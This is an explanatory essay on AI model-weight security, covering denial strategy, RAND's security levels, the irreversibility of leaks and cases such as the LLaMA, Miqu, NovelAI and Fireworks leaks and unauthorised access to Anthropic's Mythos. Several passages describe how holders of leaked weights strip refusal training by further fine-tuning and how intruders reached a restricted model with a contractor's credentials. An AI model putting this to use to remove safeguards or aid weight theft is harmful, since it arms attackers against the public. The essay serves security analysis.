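# Why a single leak of AI model weights cannot be undone, and what that means for a strategy of denial

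## What are model weights, and what does denial try to achieve?

Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on AI models that consist mostly of numbers, called weights. Developers produce the weights through long and expensive training. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them has the model. Companies with frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest capability that exists at a given date, therefore tend to keep the weights on their own machines and sell use of the model over the internet. As models became better at attacking software and answering questions about dangerous biology, guarding the weights became a matter of public security as well as a commercial concern. A strategy of denial tries to keep the most dangerous models out of attackers' hands altogether. The main worry about this strategy is that nobody can take back a stolen file, so one theft or leak might equip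 every later attacker.

### A model as a file

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units that pass signals to units in the next layer. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, which is set during training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the developer's software runs an enormous number of examples through the network, and when the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. The first stage of training, which uses the most computation, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, supplied much of the vocabulary in this field. It counts as weights all the numbers that a model learns in training, and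 the term has that meaning here.

After training, the weights are stored like any other data. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which is a lot to send over a network but fits on a few ordinary hard drives. Someone can copy them without understanding how the model works. The copy performs as the original does, and the original stays where it was, so the owner may not notice.

Producing the weights file costs far more than using it. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Running a trained model on new input, called inference, cost under half a cent per thousand tokens according to the 2024 estimate. (Tokens are the pieces of words that a language model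 reads and writes, with about four tokens to every three words.) At that rate, a dollar pays for about 150,000 words, and the money that trained GPT-4 would pay for more than eleven trillion. The gap is narrower for the hardest tasks today, because newer "reasoning" models work through long intermediate steps before they answer and so use more computing power per question. Even so, anyone who takes the weights avoids the entire cost of training.

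According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power for inference and the model's architecture, the plan of how its layers fit together. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights because many more employees work with it. A thief might also infer it from the structure of the weights.

### Using a model and having it

A customer of a closed model never has access to the weights. Requests go to the company's servers, where the model runs, and only the answers come back. The company can therefore apply safeguards, which are measures that limit what users can do with a model. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious patterns of use, and close accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a case in which Anthropic, the developer of Claude,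 discovered use of its model that could have supported the development of biological weapons. The company banned and reported accounts misusing the model, and used its findings to strengthen the safeguards.

An intruder may gain access to a model without obtaining its weights. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model on limited release, through access the company had given a contractor. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, rightly treats the episode as a serious lapse. But a company can end this kind of intrusion by revoking the access. The intruders then keep any answers they collected but can no longer use the model.

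A holder, meaning any party with a working copy of the weights whether entitled to it or not, can run the model on its own hardware or on rented machines, without the company's filters, monitoring or account system. The copy still has its refusal training, which is part of the weights, but a holder can undo that with further training. The result is an unrestricted model, one that runs without effective safeguards. Developers also keep versions without built-in safeguards for staff to use in research and safety testing, which *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls helpful-only models. A thief who stole one of those would have an unrestricted model without any further training.

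Some developers deliberately publish a model's weights for download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. These are called open-weight models. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, described such a model to CBS News as a helper that "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with". Open source is a stricter term, because it usually also requires the training code and data and a permissive licence. Bengio and colleagues list several benefits of open-weight models. People who could never pay to train a model can study one and adapt it, for example to a language that the big companies neglect, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines.

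### Denial and outmatching

Denial is the strategy of preventing attackers from obtaining a dangerous model at all. It only makes sense for closed models, since guarding one copy of a file achieves nothing if anyone can download another. Defenders concentrate on the weights partly because of their size, since an engineer can memorize an architecture but not several terabytes of numbers.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), is an example of denial at its most ambitious. It was written for the Security Level 5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with staff from AI companies, data-centre operators and former government officials. The draft is meant to stop a state operation comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to a billion dollars. It would put the weights in "weight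 enclaves", isolated zones inside a network that has no connection to the outside world. Each enclave sits in a single facility and runs only code that staff have tested and signed. The hardware at its boundary physically limits how much data can leave.

That last measure is meant to hold when the others have failed, and it might, because it makes theft slow. If the weights take up two terabytes, copying them out takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but about six months at one megabit per second, which gives the guards a good deal of time to notice. These speeds are illustrative, and the draft's actual limit could differ. The limit also hinders legitimate work, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that it may make training one model across several distant sites infeasible. They aim to give AI companies the option of this level of security by 2028 or 2029, and the ability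 to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

Outmatching instead assumes that some attackers do have the model, and relies on defences, AI systems and computing power strong enough to defeat them anyway. Google's Big Sleep is a small working example. It is an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and it helps security researchers find software flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. Bengio and colleagues relay a report that in 2025 it directly foiled efforts to exploit one such flaw. An attacker with an equally good model gains nothing from a flaw that the defender has already found and fixed. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, used the same idea in a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. In the letter, quoted by CBS News, they wrote that defenders need models comparable to the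 ones attackers use.

### The five security levels

Most writers use the scale that RAND introduced in 2024 to measure how well a company practises denial. Each of the scale's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, is defined by the kind of attacker that a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
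| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, never on staff devices; monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software interfaces that make copying hard; an insider-threat programme; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on the rate of output; four independent layers |
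| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for the weights, except in production use; eight independent layers |

RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, but for SL5 it says only that one could plausibly claim this, and in 2024 it judged SL5 out of reach. Not all companies use the scale directly. Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard, as reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), aims at high protection against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists, the company's own employees and broad, untargeted state programmes, but not states that devise novel attacks for the purpose. Outsiders can only estimate where the leading companies stand. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly SL3. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation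 FAR.AI, guessed somewhat lower for most of them, between the end of SL2 and a solid SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4.

### The argument against relying on denial

A leak here means any loss of exclusive control over weights, whether through theft, release by an employee or a mistake. In a public leak, anyone can download the weights. The argument against relying on denial is that a single leak of a sufficiently dangerous model defeats the whole strategy. This argument depends on six premises.

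1. **Copies cannot be recalled.** Once the weights are out, no developer, court or government can find and delete every copy.
2. **A holder can remove the safeguards.** Some of them never leave the company's servers, and the holder can strip out whatever came along with the weights.
3. **Copies spread beyond the first taker.** Whoever gets the weights first will publish them, sell them, share them or lose them in turn, until every attacker who wants a copy has one.
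4. **Nothing else stops a holder.** Attackers who have the weights also have, or can easily get, the chips, skills, money and materials that an attack requires.
5. **The capability stays dangerous.** What the model can do on the day of the leak it can still do years later, and the world remains vulnerable to it.
6. **A leak is likely enough over the period that matters.** Denial has to hold for as long as the model is dangerous, and over that time the chance of at least one leak is too high to accept.

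It follows that denial fails suddenly and permanently. No attacker has the model before the leak, but all of them have it soon afterward, and nothing the defender does later can reverse this.

The two parts of that conclusion depend on different premises. The "at once" part depends on how freely the copies spread and how little else a new holder needs. The "for good" part holds if the copies can't be recalled and the danger lasts. The likelihood of a leak doesn't affect either part, but it does affect whether the problem is practical or remote.

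Each premise can also fail separately, and how much of the conclusion survives depends on which one fails. If the thief is a state that keeps the weights to itself, the defender can't undo the theft but faces one newly armed opponent rather than hundreds. If copies spread to everyone but an attack still requires a laboratory or a large stock of chips, the leak arms only the few groups that have those things. If the danger lies in software flaws that defenders can repair within a year, the threat ends with the repairs, even though the copies remain. Safeguards that survived every attempt to remove them would leave a holder with something closer to what any customer can already use. And if leaks are rare enough, denial may last as long as anyone needs it to.

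The six premises don't address whether attackers would soon have obtained a similar model without the leak, either because another developer published one or because they trained their own. If so, denial would still have failed, but later, and the leak would account only for the damage attackers did with their head start.

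## Why can leaked weights not be called back?

A developer that discovers misuse of its service can ban the account, add a filter, retrain the model or withdraw it. None of these measures affects a copy running on someone else's machines. The argument against relying on denial depends on this for two of its premises, that nobody can recall the copies and that anyone holding one can remove its safeguards.

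### Access without the weights

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because it is skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, the company offered the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their own systems before attackers found the weaknesses. Mozilla used the preview to identify and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

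On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum had also gained access to Mythos, on the day Anthropic announced the programme. The report relied on one anonymous source and documents Bloomberg had seen. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) describes how they got in. They used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and they found where the model was hosted using details from an earlier data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI.

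Nothing in this reporting suggests that the group copied the weights, so cancelling their credentials or moving the model would have ended their access. But the developer has to know about the intruders first, so revocation can come late. When Bloomberg published its story, the group had been using Mythos regularly since its first day and still had access. The source also claimed they could reach other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity extended beyond the contractor's environment. The April coverage does not establish when the company shut the group out.

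The prospect of being cut off may have restrained the group in the meantime. They reportedly didn't use Mythos for offensive tasks because they wanted to avoid detection. This evidence is thin, since it comes from the same anonymous source, but it fits how a monitored service works. Users who attract attention can lose access, while someone running a copy of the weights on their own hardware has no such reason to hold back.

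David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence. Even if he was right, a foreign agency that relies on a stolen account can lose access overnight and may have its requests read by the developer.

Two months later, Anthropic showed how quickly a developer can withdraw a hosted model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June ordering it to suspend access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic announced the same day that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have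 access after US order*, found that some early testers of Mythos Preview, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept their access, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access. A developer can thus choose which hosted models to withdraw and which customers to cut off. After a public leak, the same government order would stop only the people who use the official service.

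Criminals already take over companies' paid accounts with AI providers and resell the access on a large scale, a practice Google's investigators call LLMjacking. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports their finding that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access. In each case, the losses stopped when the victim cancelled the stolen credentials.

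### Why the same measures fail on a copy

An account ban works because the server checks every request before it runs the model. Someone running leaked weights on a private machine bypasses that check. The weights are a table of numbers that other software reads, with no program inside that could contact the developer or block loading, and the software that runs models is freely available. Some engineers are working on designs meant to protect a model even after theft, for example by tying it to particular hardware, but an ordinary weights file has no such protection.

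Filters are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that run alongside the model on the developer's servers. A thief who copies only the model leaves the filters and monitoring behind, and one who copies everything can run the model without them.

Retraining the model does not undo a leak either. Suppose a developer discovers that a certain way of phrasing a question draws dangerous instructions out of its model. It can train the model to resist that phrasing and put the new version on its servers, and every customer will use the repaired model from the next request onward. With ordinary software, even people running pirated copies have some reason to want a repair, since an unpatched program leaves them open to attack. But the holder of a stolen model wants to keep the flaw, and can do so because the old file still works as it did when it was stolen.

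That leaves the possibility of hunting down the copies and deleting them. This has to succeed completely, because one surviving copy can replace all the others within hours. Suppose that investigators find each copy with a probability of 99 per cent, and that success with one copy does not affect the chances with the next. The probability of finding all of them is then 0.99 multiplied by itself once for each copy:

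| Copies in existence | Chance of finding every one |
|---|---|
| 3 | 97% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

The figures are illustrative, and 99 per cent is generous for files that people are deliberately hiding. They do show where recall is still conceivable. If the police arrest a departing employee who has the weights on one hard drive and has not yet passed them on, they may well recover everything. But they could not be certain, because an employee who had left a second copy on an unplugged drive could hand over the first and swear that no other exists, and no technical test would prove otherwise. Once strangers can download the file, nobody even knows how many copies there are.

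### Removing the refusals

Leaked weights retain the model's refusal training, but that training is shallow. Developers add it after the model has learned most of what it knows from a vast body of text. It changes how the model tends to respond to requests but leaves much of that knowledge in place, so someone who has the weights can undo it with a fairly small amount of further training.

In August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models in several years. Before the release, its researchers tried to modify the larger of the two models as they expected a capable attacker would. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that further training brought the model's refusals of unsafe requests close to zero, with little loss in general ability. Bengio and colleagues also conclude that the safeguards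 of open-weight models are easier to remove than those of closed ones, and that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

In the same experiment, the researchers went on to train the model specifically for biology and for cyberattacks, but it still performed below o3, a closed OpenAI model of that year. Removing refusals lets a holder use the abilities a model already has, but it does not make a weak model strong. OpenAI's staff also had expertise and equipment that many thieves would lack, and clumsy retraining could damage the model. But a frontier model already has frontier abilities, so a holder who removed its refusals would have little need to add anything.

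### NovelAI, October 2022

Several developers have already lost control of their weights, although none of those models came near the capability that worries the advocates of denial. In early October 2022, NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories with AI, launched a tool that generates anime-style images. The company had built it by further training Stable Diffusion, a model whose weights Stability AI had published that August. On 6 October, an intruder broke into NovelAI's account on the code-hosting service GitHub and other places where it stored files. More than 50 gigabytes of models and source code were soon circulating as a torrent.

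A torrent is a way of sharing files in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others. This needs no central server, so there is no single machine that a court could order shut down. A website that lists the torrent can delete the listing, but people who already have the file can keep sharing it. NovelAI publicly confirmed the breach within about a day and started an investigation, but the investigation could not remove the copies already on other people's computers.

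Hobbyists were soon generating pictures with the model at home, and then they began merging it with others. Two models with a common ancestor can often be merged by averaging their weights, and the result may combine the strengths of both. NovelAI's model and many others descended from Stable Diffusion. One of the most popular image models of that winter, Anything V3, appeared in November. Its makers published little about its origins, but users widely believed that it contained NovelAI's weights. Others merged Anything V3 into their own models, which were then merged again. Apart from adding to the number of copies, merging makes recall harder because the leaked weights become difficult to identify. An investigator can recognise an exact copy of a file by comparing it with the original, but a blend of five models matches none of them, and its owner may not know that it contains NovelAI's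 work.

NovelAI survived the leak, kept its subscribers, and trained better image models, which it sold through its own service. The leaked model remained in circulation, but it mattered less to the company's business as newer models overtook it.

### LLaMA, February to March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. It shared the weights with researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. On 3 March, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent of all four models, about 219 gigabytes in total. The files presumably came from someone whose application Meta had approved. Another user proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's own download instructions on GitHub, saying it would save the company bandwidth.

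LLaMA had not been trained to refuse requests, so people who had the weights had no refusal training to undo. But most people lacked a computer that could run the model. Volunteers largely solved that problem within a fortnight by writing new software. On 10 March, the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that ran the smallest LLaMA model on an ordinary laptop. A few days later, someone got it working on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, although it took several seconds to produce each word.

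On 13 March, researchers at Stanford University presented Alpaca, a version of the smallest model. They had spent less than $600 training it to follow instructions. They put a demonstration online and took it down about a week later, citing its cost and its tendency to produce false statements. This was easy because the demonstration ran on their own servers, but they had already published the training data and code, which other people used to build their own versions of Alpaca.

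Meta sent takedown notices while the weights were spreading. One, sent to GitHub around 20 March under American copyright law, targeted a popular repository called llama-dl, which held only a short script that fetched the weights from elsewhere. GitHub removed the repository, but the torrent stayed available. Meta's legal position was also uncertain, because no court had settled whether copyright covers numbers produced by a training run. On 30 March, a group of university researchers introduced Vicuna, another model built on LLaMA, with a reported training cost of around $300.

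Some of these researchers had permission from Meta and would have done their work without a leak, but the leak brought in everyone else. Gerganov's program was useful to many people because they had the weights, and they then helped to improve it.

In June 2023, after LLaMA had leaked, the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive to complain that the company had distributed the model with too little protection against fraud, malware and harassment. Meta could still change its policy for future models, but it had no way to retrieve LLaMA. In July, it published the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download and for most companies to use commercially.

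### Miqu, January 2024

On 28 January 2024, an account named Miqu Dev uploaded a language model to Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral Medium, which was then the French company Mistral's best model and available only through the company's own service. Three days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said on the social network X that the uploaded model was an older one that Mistral had trained from Llama 2 for a few early customers. He blamed the leak on an "over-enthusiastic employee" of one of those customers.

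Mensch made no serious attempt to recall the weights. He only suggested, on the model's Hugging Face page, that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral. The file stayed up, and even though it was a partial or degraded copy, it was good enough for people to build on. It had been quantised, meaning each weight was stored with fewer digits to make the file smaller, which saves memory but makes further training awkward. Within days, a user had converted it back into a standard format, though this did not restore the lost precision, and hobbyists were soon training and merging variants such as Midnight Miqu.

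Mistral had given the model to customers to run themselves, so it had less control from the start than the developers in the other cases. It could revoke a customer's permission to use the model, but the customer's employees would still have the file.

### Fireworks AI, October 2026

Fireworks AI, an American company that runs mostly open-weight AI models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two intrusions in October 2026. On 6 October, it found that someone was using its internal credentials to get into customers' accounts. On 24 October, intruders reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider that hosted them. In an update on 9 November, Fireworks said that "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" had been affected in a limited set of accounts.

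Accounts differ over which of the two Fireworks AI breaches involved model weights. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's reporting, ties them to the first. So does David (2026) in *Fireworks AI Breach*, a security engineer's summary of the company's two bulletins, which refers to "incomplete model weights". The Russian business publication Инк instead lists model weights in its account of the break-in on 24 October. That account begins on 23 October and omits the earlier intrusion, so it has probably confused the two. For the second intrusion, Greig mentions datasets and "other AI-related data", which may or may not include weights. The evidence favours the early October breach but does not quite rule out that the later one also exposed some weights.

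In either case, these were customers' models, not the weights of a frontier developer. Given what Fireworks sells, many were probably adapted versions of models that anyone can download. It is also unclear what "incomplete" meant. A file with missing layers will not perform as the original does, so a thief may have obtained nothing usable. David notes that Fireworks linked the activity to a criminal group that sells stolen access to AI models, which suggests that the intruders were more interested in accounts than in weights.

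The breach is still instructive, because the stolen goods included things that a company can revoke and things that it can't. The secrets were mostly digital keys that let one computer system into another. A key's owner can cancel it, which makes the thief's copy useless, and Fireworks set about doing so. That only helps if it happens in time. According to David, the coding company Cursor had given Fireworks a key to some of its stored data, and the attacker found further credentials there. As a result, Cursor's own systems served users a tampered software extension for about 11 hours on 29 October. No one can cancel a dataset or a set of weights. Greig reports that Notion, a maker of office software, disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted all its data there. This had no effect on anything the intruders had already taken.

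Fireworks also needed time to learn what it had lost. It said in its first bulletin that it had no evidence that anyone had reached customers' models or datasets. About a month after it first noticed the intruder, it reported in an update that someone had. LLaMA went from a leaked file to a program running on ordinary laptops in one week. If the models at Fireworks had been complete and worth having, other people could have been using and altering them for weeks before the owners knew there was anything to recall.

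### What takedowns can still do

Takedowns and licences have little effect on attackers, but they do influence people who have something to lose. A company that builds a product on stolen weights risks a lawsuit, and its customers and investors may ask where the model came from. After the LLaMA leak, the American company Together could have downloaded the torrent like anybody else. Instead, it launched the RedPajama project in April 2023 to reproduce LLaMA from scratch, starting with more than a trillion tokens of training text. It gave Meta's ban on commercial use as a reason.

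Vicuna's developers also formally complied with LLaMA's licence. At first they published only the differences between their model's weights and LLaMA's. Users had to add these to the original weights, which they were supposed to request from Meta, but anyone who had downloaded the leaked weights by torrent could use those instead.

Takedowns also make a leaked model less convenient to get. If the large hosting sites remove it, a curious amateur has to look in less reputable places and trust that a stranger's file is genuine and free of malware, and some will give up. This helps against casual misuse, such as offensive pictures made on a whim, and may prevent a good share of it. It helps much less against criminal groups and intelligence services, the kind of attackers denial is mainly meant to stop, because they have the patience to look for the file and do not fear a copyright notice.

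Developers can sometimes learn who leaked a model even when they cannot get it back. Mensch mentioned that the miqu file carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can show whose copy it was. If a developer gives each customer a differently marked copy, a customer who leaks one risks losing its contract and perhaps being sued for damages, so it has good reason to watch its employees more closely. Watermarks may therefore prevent some later leaks by people within reach of the law. But a foreign intelligence service has less to fear from being identified, and a holder who retrains or merges the weights may make the mark harder to detect.

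## Does one theft arm every later attacker, or only the thief?

Someone who steals a frontier model may have good reasons not to share it. A criminal can charge more for something scarce, and an intelligence agency gains more from a model that its rivals lack. The argument against relying on denial assumes that a stolen frontier model would spread as NovelAI's and Meta's models did, but those reached many people within days because somebody put them where anyone could download them.

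### Three kinds of leak

What the first thief does with the weights largely determines how many attackers get the model and how much its developer knows about the spread.

| Event | Who gains the model | How soon | Would the developer know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public leak | Anyone who can download it | Hours or days | Almost certainly, though it may take days to confirm whose model it is |
| Sale to a few buyers | The seller and whoever pays | Probably weeks or months, while the seller finds buyers and convinces them that the file is genuine | Perhaps, if the seller advertises or a buyer talks |
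| Secret theft by a state | One government, and the agencies or companies it chooses | As soon as it has the computers ready | Possibly not for years |

Nobody has publicly documented a sale of frontier weights, so we can only reason from the incentives of buyers and sellers. A seller wants few copies in circulation, because each one lowers the price of the next. But buyers can't verify a promise of exclusivity, and any of them can recover part of the cost by reselling the file. The seller then has a competitor with an identical product, and the price may fall until poorer attackers can afford it. Some buyers would slow this down by choosing to keep their advantage rather than sell it. Fear of the police would also slow it down, since any new customer might be an undercover officer.

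A thief can also arm other attackers without giving them the weights. The thief could run the unrestricted model on its own servers and charge for each request, much as criminals already resell access to hijacked accounts. Many people could use the model this way, but if police seized the servers, every user would lose access at once.

Secret thefts by states are the hardest to study, because the successful ones may never become public. The SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019, gives some idea of how patient such thieves can be. A group that investigators link to Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor, or secret entry point, in updates to a widely used program for managing company networks. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, said that about 18,000 organisations installed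 the backdoor, but the group used it to plant malicious software in only a little over 200 of them and went undetected for about 14 months. Nevo added that China was exploiting a different weakness in SolarWinds during the same period. A company that discovers one intruder therefore can't assume it was the only one.

No state has been publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier model's weights. This is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened, since a careful thief would leave no trace. The copying that American officials have openly complained about is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Distillation does not give the developer the larger model's weights and, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities.

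### Would a state keep a stolen model to itself?

*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, imagines a theft of this kind. In mid-2026, Chinese leaders consider stealing Agent-1, the best model of a fictional American company called OpenBrain. They expect to succeed only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. They can take Agent-1 now or wait for a better model, which may by then be too well defended to steal. They wait, and steal Agent-1's successor, Agent-2, in February 2027.

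A monitoring system notices the transfer, but the weights still reach DeepCent, China's leading AI company, which wants to use Agent-2 to speed up its research. The American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little immediate damage because China has moved much of its computing power to a site without outside connections. Russia also tries to steal the model but fails because it started too late and put its spies in the wrong places. In a related scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the stolen Agent-2 again ends up with DeepCent.

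The theft in *AI 2027* is a disaster for American policy, but it arms only one state. No ransomware gang or terrorist group gets a copy, and the United States knows at once which opponent to worry about. The story isn't evidence of how likely this outcome is, but it does show a consideration missing from the argument against denial. The thief has plans for the model, and sharing it might spoil them.

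A state that published stolen weights would arm its own rivals along with everybody else's, and criminals could turn the model on that state's banks and hospitals. Publication would also reveal the theft, so the victim could look for the spies and software flaws that made it possible, and might retaliate. China is reluctant to let its own companies' strongest models go abroad, so it seems unlikely to give away a better one that it took great trouble to steal. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that the commerce ministry had drafted a ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, and that "world-leading" language models could face restrictions too. Alibaba had also held back the weights of its newest flagship model. Charles Li, an analyst at the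 security firm TeamT5, told them that Beijing increasingly sees these capabilities as "strategic assets".

A state that steals a model may also have reasons to publish it. Most Chinese developers have released their best models for anyone to download, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* credits this for their popularity around the world, including in the United States. Giving models away brings in little revenue, and the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. But a state that lacked the chips to exploit a stolen model fully might decide that destroying a rival's lead was worth more than keeping a private copy. It could also let a domestic company retrain the model and publish the result as its own work, which would win users without admitting the theft. And a state with few computer networks to protect has less to fear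 from hackers equipped with the published model.

On balance, the reasons for secrecy look stronger for a large state with its own AI industry, and more so as models become more dangerous. They are weaker for a poor or isolated state. But the thief's intentions matter only while it keeps control of the file.

### More holders, more ways out

A state that steals a model has to guard it against the same threats the original developer faced. Its engineers need access to run the model, its companies may want copies, and other states will try to steal it. The thief's security may be better or worse than the developer's, but the theft still adds to the risk of another leak, because the developer keeps its copy and the weights can now leak from either of them.

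Some of that risk comes from people who release the weights on purpose. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations in which each member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, and no member can stop the others. It assumes that all the members want what is best for everyone but judge it imperfectly. If the step is harmful, most of them may see this and hold back, but one member who is too optimistic can still take it. Group discussion tends to average out such errors, but in these situations the most optimistic member can act alone.

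The mathematics is short. Let *V* be the true value of the step, which is negative if the step does harm. Each member's estimate is *V* plus a random error, and a member acts if the estimate comes out above zero. If *p* is the chance that one member wrongly does so, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* members acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which the true value of acting is −1 and the errors in members' estimates of it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single member has about a 16 per cent chance of acting. With four members, the chance that somebody acts is about 50 per cent, and with ten it is 82 per cent. The chance rises because more people could make the mistake, even though each member's chance of making it stays the same.

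LLaMA and miqu fit this pattern fairly well. In each case one person was enough to leak the weights, however many of Meta's approved researchers or Mistral's customers respected the terms. Whoever uploaded the files may well have believed, as many respectable people do, that open access would do more good than harm.

The model fits thieves less well, because they may not be trying to serve the common good. A criminal might publish weights for fame, or a spy might sell them for money. But the arithmetic works whatever the motive, as long as each holder has some chance of releasing the weights, and those chances can differ widely. Suppose that four careful agencies each have a 1 per cent chance of releasing them and a fifth holder, a hacker group, has a 50 per cent chance. The chance that at least one of the five does so is about 52 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the hackers, so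 the identity of the holders can matter more than their number.

History gives some reason to expect states to be careful. Bostrom and colleagues note that the workings of the hydrogen bomb stayed secret until the late 1970s, although four governments are thought to have known them. None of the four chose to publish. Staff at an American magazine, *The Progressive*, eventually worked out the mechanism from public information and printed it because they thought nuclear secrecy was bad for democracy. Nobody could reconstruct a particular model's weights that way.

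*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a reply to the paper, objects to treating the curse as a flaw that afflicts any group of agents. Members who know about the curse can correct for it by acting only when their own estimate of the action's value is well above zero, a remedy that Bostrom and colleagues also work out. This remedy is unlikely to help much with stolen weights, because the holders may not know how many others there are, and the dangerous ones are not trying to correct for anything. Another reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends people who act without permission and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice to hold back. This is a fair objection to condemning every unauthorised release, but it doesn't make a release any less likely once many people hold the file.

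### The Shadow Brokers

The closest historical parallel to a leaked frontier model is probably the loss of hacking tools by the US National Security Agency (NSA). One of the tools, EternalBlue, was code that exploited a flaw in how Windows shares files over a network. It let an intruder run programs on someone else's computer without a password. The NSA had kept the flaw from Microsoft for more than five years so it could keep using it.

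In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some of the National Security Agency's (NSA) hacking tools and offered to auction others. How the group got them is still unknown. Fortune (2017) reported a widespread belief that it was a front for the Russian government. Suspicion also fell on Harold Martin, a contractor accused of taking about 50 terabytes of NSA data, but the group kept posting messages while he was in custody.

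On 7 January 2017, the group announced another auction, which included DoublePulsar, a backdoor that attackers later installed using EternalBlue. emptywheel's *The Shadow Brokers Vulnerability Equities Process* (2017) calculates that the NSA had at least 96 days to warn Microsoft before the tools became public. Officials told the *Washington Post* that the agency did so after learning of EternalBlue's theft, according to Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*. Microsoft cancelled its regular February security updates and released a patch for the flaw on 14 March. At that point, as Russo notes, the Shadow Brokers had shown only screenshots of a list of codenamed files, so an outsider could not have known what needed fixing.

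The public heard much less than Microsoft did. The March bulletin listed the flaws as not exploited, and Microsoft credited nobody with finding them, as Ullrich (2017) pointed out in *ETERNALBLUE*. Many organisations treated the patch as routine and delayed installing it.

The auctions found no buyer, and on 14 April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue for free. Security experts warned that amateurs all over the world could now use it, according to Fortune. But Ullrich's organisation, the SANS Internet Storm Center, kept its public alert level at green because a patch was available. Within two weeks, attackers had infected more than 200,000 computers with the leaked tools.

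On 12 May, four weeks after publication, a worm called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to copy itself from one machine to the next without anyone clicking on anything. It scrambled the files on each computer and demanded a ransom of $300 to $600. It reached more than 300,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across Britain. The main suspect is the Lazarus Group, a team of hackers linked to North Korea. Microsoft took the unusual step of releasing free patches for old versions of Windows it no longer supported, but they came too late for many victims.

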